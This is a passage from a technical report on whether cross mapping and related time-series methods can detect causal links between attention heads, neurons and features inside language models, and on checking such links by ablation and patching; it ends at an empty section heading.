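A test at any fixed lag can miss even a perfect link of this kind. Let $Y(t) = X(t - D(t))$, where $D(t)$ is the distance to the attended token. If X's values are unrelated from step to step, and $D$ does not depend on them, then

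$$\mathrm{corr}\big(Y(t),\, X(t-l)\big) = \Pr(D = l)$$

If $D$ is equally likely to be any of 100 distances, the correlation is only 0.01 at each distance, even though every value of Y is an exact copy of some value of X. An analyst would need about 38,000 independent steps to have an even chance of detecting a correlation that small at the 5% level. The link is easier to find when X changes slowly, because it matters less which value of X the analyst uses, but slow series are also more prone to false links.

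Sometimes the source stays at the same position, so the lag grows by one at every step. The countdown heads, for example, keep attending to the same token in the request. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that some heads in reasoning models concentrate on particular sentences, even in a measure that includes only attention from at least four sentences later.

An analyst who has also recorded the attention weights could pair each value of a head's series with the driver's value at the token the head attends to most. This would correct for the changing distance but wouldn't prove influence, because *Thought Anchors* notes that attention weights do not necessarily indicate causal links.

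Attention sinks cause a different problem by switching the links between processes on and off. A quarter of the heads in Mistral-7B put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for 22.6% or more of the tokens. At those tokens, a head's output contains little information about the rest of the text, so a series can look unrelated to a driver that affects it strongly at other times.

### Replaying a generated text

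A model's activations are the same, apart from rounding, whether it is generating an answer or processing the finished text in one pass. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared the two runs for 2,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the last hidden layer at the 2,048th token of each answer. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% had the same exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, in both runs. Among all 4,096 values, 91.5% did, because rounding has more effect on small values.

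The influences differ, however, because a higher layer can affect a lower one at the next step only while the model is choosing the tokens. Any method that uses only the activation series must give the same result for both runs, so it can't show whether this influence was present.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, discuss the same limit for a customer checking that a company is running the model it advertises. A dishonest company could write any text, compute the model's activations on it afterwards and pass an activation check. They call such a check a proof of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". Their test of generation also uses the random sampling seed. When an honest provider and a checker use the same seed, they pick the same token more than 98% of the time.

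One could defend cross mapping by arguing that the replayed series still reflect the process that first produced the text, just as a film of a fish population supports the same conclusions about the fish no matter how often someone plays it. The inferred links would then describe the original run, which the replay only copies. This argument is reasonable as long as the same model wrote the text.

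When a second model reads the first one's text, nothing inside the second model affects the tokens, so its higher layers can't influence its lower ones through the text. But if the second model is an exact copy of the first, its series are identical to the first model's, and cross mapping will find the same apparent feedback from higher layers to lower ones. It will also link the two models in both directions, although influence can only run from the first model, through the text, to the second.

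Separately trained models are less alike, but some of their neurons have correlated activations. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran five such models on the same 5 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation with any neuron in another model was more than 0.5 above a baseline. Late in training, 5.7% of neurons met this standard.

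Whole sets of activations correspond much more closely. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate one model's activations from another's on the same prompts, in both directions for every pair among seven models. The estimates were good enough for them to reuse a hallucination probe built for one model on the activations of another. This confirms that a two-way map can exist between systems that don't influence each other. But the maps used the final token of each prompt and every layer at once, so they are only weak evidence about single series.

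### Why missed links may be more common

These arguments show that false links are possible, but not that they are frequent. A shared driver can cause false links only if a series carries a lot of information about the text, and one number per token may carry very little.

A delay vector with 14 values, each stored in 16 bits, can hold at most 224 bits. An answer of 500 tokens contains about 1,350 bits, at the rate of 2.7 bits per token measured for Qwen2.5-32B on philosophy articles. So although the text determines the series, a single delay vector from that series cannot determine the whole text.

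Two series can also respond to different aspects of the same token. Suppose each token affects the model through $K$ independent, normally distributed quantities with equal variance, unrelated from one token to the next. Series X adds them up with weights $w_X$, and series Y with weights $w_Y$. The best possible skill for estimating either series from the other is then

$$\frac{|w_X \cdot w_Y|}{\lVert w_X\rVert\,\lVert w_Y\rVert}$$

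For randomly chosen weights, this is typically about $1/\sqrt K$, which is 1 when only one quantity matters and about 0.1 when 100 do. The earlier linear examples of shared drivers gave high skills because the driver in each had a single value per step.

A skill of 0.1 could be statistically significant with about 400 independent steps, so a significance test on long recordings might detect weak links between many pairs of series. An analyst would need to consider the size of the skill as well as its p-value.

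Many series contain less information than this calculation assumes. If a sparse-autoencoder feature is active at one token in 800, independently at each token, about 98% of its 14-step delay vectors contain only zeros. Attention heads are active more often, but they combine several functions. In Oskin's measurements, the median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common type of target. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each attention feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. One head's output may therefore contain only part of a quantity that drives another component.

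Sampling might also help tell series apart. In a repetition loop, two features can follow the same cycle even if they respond to different properties of the tokens. Random choices break the loop and let those properties vary separately. In Cobey and Baskerville's epidemic simulations, modest noise similarly helped the lag test find the right direction.

But each simulated strain also had its own dynamics. In a language model, the sampled token reaches every series at once, and rounding error is the only noise specific to each head. Sampling can therefore separate features only if they respond to different properties of a token.

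Whether false or missed links are more common probably depends on the text. In lists, tables and loops, only a few quantities change and many series can track them closely, so false links should be common. In varied prose, a single series probably contains too little information about the others, so missed links should be more common than strong false ones.

### Models with a memory that fades

Recurrent networks fit the assumptions of cross mapping better in one respect. They carry an internal state of fixed size from each step to the next:

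$$r_t = F(r_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input and $r_t$ is the state. State-space language models also work this way. A series from such a model can influence its own future, unlike an activation series from a transformer on replay.

Recurrent networks can still synchronise with their input. Researchers call this the echo state property because, as *Reservoir Computing With Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, the influence of past inputs fades like an echo. *Reservoir Computing with Generalized Readout based on Generalized Synchronization* (2024) defines a network as having this property if two copies of it, started in different states and given the same input, converge. *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025) tests such networks for this convergence.

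As in the earlier linear examples, how easily cross mapping can find the direction of influence should depend on how quickly a unit's value decays. A unit that keeps half its value at each step could easily appear to drive its own input. One that keeps 99% still has about 88% of its original value after 13 steps, so this error would be much less likely. There appear to be no published measurements of decay rates in trained state-space language models, so it isn't clear which case is more common.

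A transformer's memory doesn't have to fade in this way, because a head may attend more strongly to a token 1,000 steps back than to one ten steps back. Recent text alone is therefore less likely to determine a series, which reduces the risk of false links but also makes real links harder to detect with a short delay vector.

Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) compared the two designs directly, though without cross mapping, in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*. They trained one-layer transformers and state-space models to predict noisy series from systems with unobserved variables. Both could learn to represent the unobserved variables, but the state-space models already did so more effectively before training. This suggests that their states are better records of recent input. The state-space models wouldn't necessarily give fewer false links, though, because a better record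 of a shared driver also makes unconnected series easier to estimate from one another.

### Results that would show either side wrong

Researchers could test both positions with existing models. One side predicts that synchrony with the text will produce many false links, while the other predicts that single series contain too little information for cross mapping to find many links at all.

| Test | Evidence against widespread false links | Evidence against widespread missed links |
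|---|---|---|
| Pairs of heads in the same layer, on replay | Links are no more common than between runs on unrelated texts | Many pairs show high skill that converges |
| Two separately trained models reading the same text | Few links between the models | Many strong links between the models |
| Links from higher to lower layers on human-written text | Few links | As many links as on text the model wrote |
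| Different prompts followed by the same long passage | Most series remain different | Most series soon match, so recent text determines them |
| Pairs with a known one-way influence | Cross mapping finds only the real direction | Cross mapping finds most of the real links |

The same-layer test is the simplest because every link it finds is false. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 31,744 ordered pairs of heads that share a layer. At a 5% threshold, a well-calibrated test would link about 1,590 of them by chance. A much higher number across many kinds of text would support the synchrony argument. A number near 1,590 would count against the argument but wouldn't show that cross mapping works, since a method that misses every real link would give the same result.

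## Time-series studies of model internals during generation

As of early December 2026, no paper on arXiv appears to use convergent cross mapping to find which processes inside a language model drive others. Researchers have recorded internal values across tokens for other purposes, and several have linked the resulting time series into networks. Some then altered the components they had singled out, which shows whether those components matter but usually doesn't test the links between them.

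### Cross mapping, Granger causality and transfer entropy

Ostrow and colleagues use cross mapping to score how faithfully a network represents its input. The score measures whether moments that are close together in a layer's output are also close together in the Lorenz system, which they trained the network to predict. The direction of influence was already known, because the Lorenz series was the network's input.

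A pilot study called navi-SAD applied delay embedding to individual attention heads, using 40 samples. Embedding each head separately is the first step of cross mapping, but it does not test whether one head's time series can be used to recover another's.

Older methods such as Granger causality and transfer entropy have also hardly been used on time series of model internals. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies Granger's definition to text and points out that a prompt meets it whenever the prompt is informative about the next token. *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) uses the name "transfer entropy" for the change in one layer's entropy when an attention layer is masked. This measures the effect of an intervention and does not use a series across tokens.

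Other papers use transformers to find causal links between variables in outside data, not between parts of the transformer. Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023), in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, trained transformers to forecast the activity of simulated neurons, then used the attention weights to infer which neurons influence which. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also connects transformers with causal discovery in time series.

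### Lagged links between features

The nearest thing to a Granger test on a language model's internals comes from Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder that learns features and the links between them together. The activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ is

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{20}\sum_j B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

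The coefficients $B$ link a feature to others up to 20 tokens earlier, $M$ links features at the same token, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero. For each pair of features, Song and colleagues kept the largest $B$ across all lags.

They trained this on Pythia-160M's activations over 50 million tokens of existing text. One link ran from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed" in legal documents, and another, with a coefficient of 0.81, from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. In a test on legal text with a known pattern, the coefficient for the expected link was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all coefficients, compared with 0.54 times for an ordinary sparse autoencoder followed by regression.

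These links can't be causal, although Song and colleagues call them that. All the features come from the same layer and the text was fixed, so the architecture prevents the features from influencing one another, as it did for the persistent features that Luo and colleagues studied. The link from "appeals" to "affirmed" more likely exists because court opinions tend to use the two words in that order. The links are still a useful description of which features follow which.

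The proof that the method finds the right links doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, whereas each new token changes many features at once. The method worked well on simulated data, but that data was generated from the equation the method assumes. The steering experiments test whether the method finds meaningful features, but not whether changing one feature changes those linked to it.

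### Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to this report's setting because they recorded models during generation. They used the length of each head's output vector as its time series, and gave each model 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to story writing. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to answers of up to 2,048 tokens, generated with greedy decoding from ten school maths questions. They also estimated the dimension of each layer.

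Both studies use integrated information decomposition, which starts from the information that two heads' current values give about their next values:

$$I\big(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}\big)$$

The method divides this total into 16 parts according to how the heads hold the information before and after the step. Information is redundant if either head alone provides it, unique if only one head does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For example, if a value is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it.

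The studies use two of the 16 parts. The redundancy score measures information that is redundant at both steps, and the synergy score measures information that is synergistic at both. Zhang and colleagues define redundancy by a minimum, so the redundancy score is the smallest of four quantities:

$$R = \min_{i,j} I\big(X^i_t;\, X^j_{t+1}\big), \qquad i, j \in \{1, 2\}$$

Write $I(12;1)$ for the information that both current values give about head 1's next value, and so on. Their definitions then reduce the synergy score to

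$$S = I(12;12) - \max_i I(i;12) - \max_j I(12;j) + \max_i I(i;1) + \max_i I(i;2) - \max_i \min_j I(i;j)$$

They estimate these quantities by treating the series as Gaussian. Two values with correlation $\rho$ then share $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits, which is about 0.21 bits when $\rho = 0.5$. A Gaussian estimate detects only linear relationships, so it would miss much of what cross mapping was designed to find.

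Neither score measures whether one head influences the other, as three simple pairs show. In each pair, every nonzero correlation between one step and the next has an absolute value of 0.5.

| Pair of heads | Does one influence the other? | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same series | No | 0.21 | 0 |
| Two unrelated series, each correlated with its own previous value | No | 0 | 0.42 |
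| B depends on A's previous value, and A is random | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the two unrelated heads in the second row get the highest synergy score of the three, because the minimum compares only amounts of information, regardless of whether the content is the same. In the third row, all the information moves from being unique to A to being unique to B, which is one of the 14 parts that neither study uses.

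The scores also have no direction, since swapping the two heads changes neither score. Each study then averages a head's scores over all its pairs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtract one rank from the other, while Zhang and colleagues subtract the scores themselves. The resulting ranking of heads doesn't show which pairs were linked.

In both studies, the middle layers were mainly synergistic and the early and late layers mainly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found this in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and also in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they recorded "experts" (blocks that the model switches on for some tokens) instead of heads. The pattern was less regular in some of Zhang and colleagues' models. In Llama-3.1-8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternated through the middle layers, and in Qwen3-4B the synergistic region came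 earlier.

Given the examples in the table, the pattern could mean that heads in the outer layers follow the same properties of the text, while heads in the middle layers follow different ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that the middle heads combine information from one another.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the pattern comes from learning, because Pythia-1B lacked it at the start of training and developed it gradually. But an untrained model also writes gibberish, so if each version of the model was recorded on its own output, the text changed along with the network. Running the same text through every version would separate the effect of training on the network from the effect of the text.

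Another limitation is that the scores use a one-step lag, so they miss most of the routes by which one head could affect another. Influence up the residual stream happens within the same generation step, and most of the non-sink attention that Oskin measured went further back than the previous token.

### What happened when they altered the heads

Both teams checked their rankings by intervening. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads in order of synergy and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, keeping the text the same as in the unaltered run. The probabilities changed more than in five repeats with heads switched off in random order. They also added random noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most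 redundant heads.

They also trained selected heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning, with five runs for each choice of heads. Training the more synergistic half gave accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half, and about 5.0 standard deviations higher than training the more redundant half. When they trained on worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

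Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed heads cumulatively from Gemma3-12B-IT. Accuracy on school maths fell most when they removed the synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed the redundant heads first.

These results are good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they show less clearly why those heads matter. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection is spread over the whole model, so part of the difference could be due to depth. Choosing the random heads from the same layers would settle this. Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which helps only a little.

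Neither team tested a link between two heads, because both measured the effect on the model's output. Zhang and colleagues did measure effects between whole layers. In one experiment, they skipped a layer only while the model read the prompt, then measured how much later layers changed as it wrote the answer. Skipping middle layers generally had the largest effect. The experiment shows influence across generation steps in a known direction, and it doesn't depend on the synergy scores.

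### Networks built from correlations

Three other groups built networks from ordinary correlations or a related method. Unlike cross mapping, these methods ignore token order, so shuffling the recorded time steps while keeping each step's values together would not change the networks.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B as it read short prompts, such as three examples of countries and their capitals followed by a fourth country. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and directed each link from the lower layer to the higher one. They then discarded features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each connected group of the remaining features as a component.

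Sparse features can easily reach such a high correlation. If two features are both active at the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not the one in the lower layer affects the one in the higher layer. The order of the layers allows the lower feature to affect the higher one, but doesn't show that it does.

Deng and colleagues got good results when they altered the components themselves. They switched off the component for the country or word in the prompt, or for the relation asked about, and amplified a different one. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model then gave the answer matching the amplified component.

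| Task | Country or word changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, altering only the most influential feature succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time, so the groups added something. But Deng and colleagues chose the components partly by what happened when they switched them off. A comparison with equally large groups of features chosen without using correlations, such as all those active at the country's name, would show how much the correlations contributed. The experiments also didn't test the links within a component, which would require switching off the lower feature and checking whether the higher one changes.

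In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. They recorded the outputs of the MLPs in every layer and used independent component analysis, which treats the recorded signals as mixtures of a few statistically independent sources. The neurons that contribute strongly to one source form a "functional network".

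To test whether the networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten components from a pooled set of 100 texts and used them as templates to look for similar networks in each of 100 other texts. They counted a match when the overlap between two networks was more than 20% of their combined size. Across news, encyclopedia articles, maths and code, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The lower counts could equally mean that the method fails to find stable networks in larger models.

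Liu and colleagues also report that masking certain networks, typically containing less than 2% of the neurons, seriously harmed performance. When they added networks back, they matched the original performance with less than a tenth of the MLP neurons. As with the attention heads, this is evidence that the neurons matter, but it doesn't show which ones influence which.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, fed language models web text in stretches of 256 to 1,024 tokens and correlated every pair of neurons in a layer. They then trained a probe to predict the model's perplexity on each text from these correlations alone. For GPT-2, the probe explained 91% of the variation in perplexity on new texts, while a similar probe on the activations explained 39%. With only the strongest 1% of the correlations, the probe still explained more than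 60%.

These networks are the clearest case of correlation without influence, since neurons in the same layer cannot affect one another when a fixed text is replayed through the model. Repetitive text, for example, could both strengthen the correlations and make the next token easier to predict. Zheng and colleagues also intervened on the 1% most connected neurons in Qwen2.5 models, and take the results as evidence that the models use this structure. But a neuron can be important even if none of its measured connections reflects real influence.

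### Whether these studies control for the text

None of these designs removes the tokens as a common cause of the series it compares.

| Study | What the links or scores use | Direction | What the researchers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Linear effects over 20 tokens | From earlier to later tokens | Individual features, not links |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Information shared over one step | None | Ranked heads; whole layers |
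| Deng and colleagues | Correlation at the same token | From the order of the layers | Groups of features |
| Liu and colleagues | Independent sources at the same token | None | Groups of neurons |
| Zheng and colleagues | Correlation at the same token | None | Highly connected neurons |

Cross mapping would improve on these methods by detecting nonlinear relationships and using several past values of a series, but it would have the same problem with the text.

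Researchers can already run a version of the same-layer test on the recordings of attention heads. If pairs of heads within a layer score as highly as pairs from different layers, the scores probably reflect the text. Researchers could also subtract each head's average output for the current token. This would remove the simplest effect of a shared token, but not the effect of shared context.

Slow trends need a separate check. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) tracked how widely models spread their attention while answering questions, and found that every model tested spread it more widely in the last fifth of the answer than in the first. Part of this increase may be automatic, since a longer answer has more tokens to attend to. A head that attended evenly to all tokens would have an entropy of 6.6 bits after 100 tokens and 7.6 bits after 200. Two heads whose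 entropy rises this way could show the kind of false link that Yuan and Shou found between unrelated trending series.

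## Checking inferred links by intervening on the model

An analyst with a model's weights can check an inferred link directly, which ecologists can rarely do. If the analyst runs the model twice on the same text and changes head A's output in the second run, any difference in head B beyond rounding error is an effect of A. These measurements can be used to check the results of cross mapping, although each way of making them has its own errors.

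### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output. To measure the effect of A on B, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record B's activation series.
2. Run the same text again, replacing A's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many texts (mean ablation).
3. Subtract one series for B from the other.

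*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, an online write-up, applies this to sparse-autoencoder features. For the prompt "Copyright (C", its author ablated each feature in turn, recorded the changes in the next layer's features, and kept the largest changes as links. One chain of linked features responded to text inside parentheses. On another prompt, GPT-2 gave a closing parenthesis a probability of 42.2%. Ablating the chain lowered this almost to zero, while ablating the same number of other features in the same layers lowered it by 3 percentage points.

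The chains held up less well in broader tests. Ablating features on random web text, where they should have been irrelevant, changed the output in seemingly random ways. Ablating everything except the chosen features ruined the output. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence of a link unless it exceeds the effect of a comparable control.

Activation patching is more specific. It replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in":

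1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a component to patch.
3. Run the Louvre prompt and save the component's output.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the component's own.
5. Measure how far the model's scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for the other components.

To test a link between two components, the analyst would measure B instead of the scores in the fifth step. The result covers only what differs between the prompts, so this pair of prompts would reveal components that handle the landmark but not ones that handle the language of the prompt.

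The effect of a patch also depends on which run receives it. Suppose B responds if either A1 or A2 carries the information that the Colosseum is the subject. Putting A1's Louvre output into the Colosseum run doesn't change B, because A2 still carries the information, but putting A1's Colosseum output into the Louvre run does. If B needs both A1 and A2, the first patch changes B and the second doesn't. An answer key should therefore use patches in both directions and count a link if either one changes B.

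Ordinary patching measures A's total effect on B, including any effect that passes through components in between. Path patching isolates the direct effect by changing only the part of B's input that comes directly from A. Total effects are the fairer standard for ordinary cross mapping, because Cummins and colleagues proved that reconstruction cannot distinguish direct links from indirect chains. Path patching would be the right standard for methods that claim to remove indirect links.

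### Backup components and combined effects

When researchers ablate one component, others can make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this for whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single heads across ordinary training text, where the compensation is partial and noisy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 10 units to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

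Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups do not switch on in response to damage. They gave four models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these core neurons to a series of doses $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal value, at $-1$ they have the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth, and at 0 they are halfway between. In this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line:

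$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they opposed the core neurons even in the unaltered model. Ablating the core removes that opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

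If this explanation is right, the link from a component to its backup exists during normal operation, and a cross-mapping result that shows the link would be correct. This is also a reason to measure several doses, because a slope shows the strength of a link better than a single ablation of arbitrary size.

Testing components one at a time can miss links. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, altered pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect often differed from the sum of the separate effects. Testing every pair of possible drivers would take a lot of compute, but an analyst could test a random sample of pairs to estimate how much single-component tests miss.

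### Activations that the model would never produce

Patching can create combinations of values that do not occur on ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius $r$ centred on zero. Copying the first neuron's value from $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$, both natural points, gives $(r, r)$, which is about 41% farther from the centre than any natural point. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate routes that the model never normally uses.

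Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) measured how often interventions succeed through pathways that are otherwise inactive. To four models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they added hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then switched these pathways off to identify exactly which interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they trained an intervention to produce the intended answer. For three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of the intervention's successes came mainly through the added pathway.

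Results were more reassuring in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. This check can miss routes in which each neuron's value is natural but the combination is not. Interventions that researchers train to achieve a result therefore seem riskier than patches that copy a natural output.

A simple precaution is to compare the altered activations with natural variation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), altered activations in Gemma 3 were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Passing such a check does not prove that an intervention is safe. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing at identifying successes that used a planted pathway.

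### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs estimate many links at once instead of intervening on each component. Ameisen and colleagues construct them as follows:

1. Train a set of sparse features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, and replace the MLPs with them.
2. For one prompt, add correction terms so that the replacement matches the model's activations exactly. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values.
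3. Calculate the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output.
5. Alter some of the remaining features in the original model to check the predicted effects.

A source with activation 2 and a connecting weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature's input. With attention fixed, that input is exactly the sum of such contributions. A threshold then determines whether the feature becomes active.

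Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect that ablating the first had on the second, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an alteration, the replacement model changed in much the same direction as the original model (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

Holding attention patterns fixed can hide the most important link. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their attribution graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that a head attended to that name because it followed "Aunt". Their perturbation experiments also held attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal the omission.

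Checking cross mapping against an attribution graph would therefore give biased results, because a correctly detected effect on attention would count as an error. Patching avoids this bias if attention is left free to change.

### Information that is present but has no detected effect

Like cross mapping, a probe can recover information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a complex enough probe can achieve high accuracy just by exploiting noise. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

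*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared how well a variable could be read from a model with how well it could be controlled throughout training. It tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints between 1,000 and 143,000 training steps. At every size and checkpoint, a linear probe read the target variable from the residual stream almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.990.

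Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and measured the change in the answer score, which is the score of the right token minus that of its strongest competitor. Random directions of the same length provided the comparison:

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $e$ is the change produced by the probe's direction, and $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes produced by random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, $z$ was between −2 and 2, so steering had no detectable effect. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering moved the score away from the right answer. It helped in only one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000. If $z$ were normally distributed and steering had no effect, about two of the 48 values would fall outside this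 range by chance, so each of the five exceptions is weak evidence on its own.

The result is good evidence that a direction that works for reading a variable need not work for controlling the answer. The added vector was probably not too small to have an effect, since in the final 12-billion-parameter model it was nearly half the typical size (2.16) of the activation's natural component along the probe's direction. The effect also stayed flat at the other strengths Xun tried.

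But the null result does not show that the models made no use of the variable:

- **Another direction may matter.** A probe finds a direction that separates the classes, while later layers may read the same information along a different one.
- **The edit covered one site.** Other layers or positions may have carried the variable as well.
- **Some models could not yet do the task.** At the first checkpoint, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores were barely better than chance at identifying the right answer. A variable can hardly steer a behaviour that the model has not learned.
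- **The test could miss small effects.** No effect in the study exceeded 0.016, while a typical random direction changed the score by 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the largest.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of direction can matter. The researchers broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on their match to the probe and 1% for random features.

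The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds, at 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. They had also selected the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, so a larger effect is unsurprising. The experiment still shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter.

### Features that are only partly causal

An intervention can also confirm a link but show that it is weaker than it appeared in the recordings. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) followed a set of features in GPT-2 small through five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting features, testing them by intervention, changing the text, and using the features as monitors. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears once.

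Patching one head in layer 9 could restore the whole difference between a correct and a corrupted run. A sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer had features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of these features lowered the right answer's lead by about 0.7 on prompts with its name and had almost no effect on other prompts. The lead started at about 3.7, so the model usually still gave the right answer.

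The model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen features were ablated together, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. But the test is weaker than it sounds. The most selective features corresponded to different names, so ablating fifteen of them probably removed only one or two that were relevant to any given prompt.

Among the ten most selective features, the more selective ones also tended to have smaller effects when ablated (correlation −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it does not establish that selectivity and causal effect are negatively related. Still, it counts against using selectivity to rank features by importance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same general point about scores calculated from observations alone.

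Rewording the prompts gave the most useful result for testing cross mapping. The features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect of the patched head barely changed. The strength of a link can therefore depend on the text even when the activation series looks much the same, so an analyst should check inferred links by running interventions on the same texts that produced the series.

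### A proposed validation experiment

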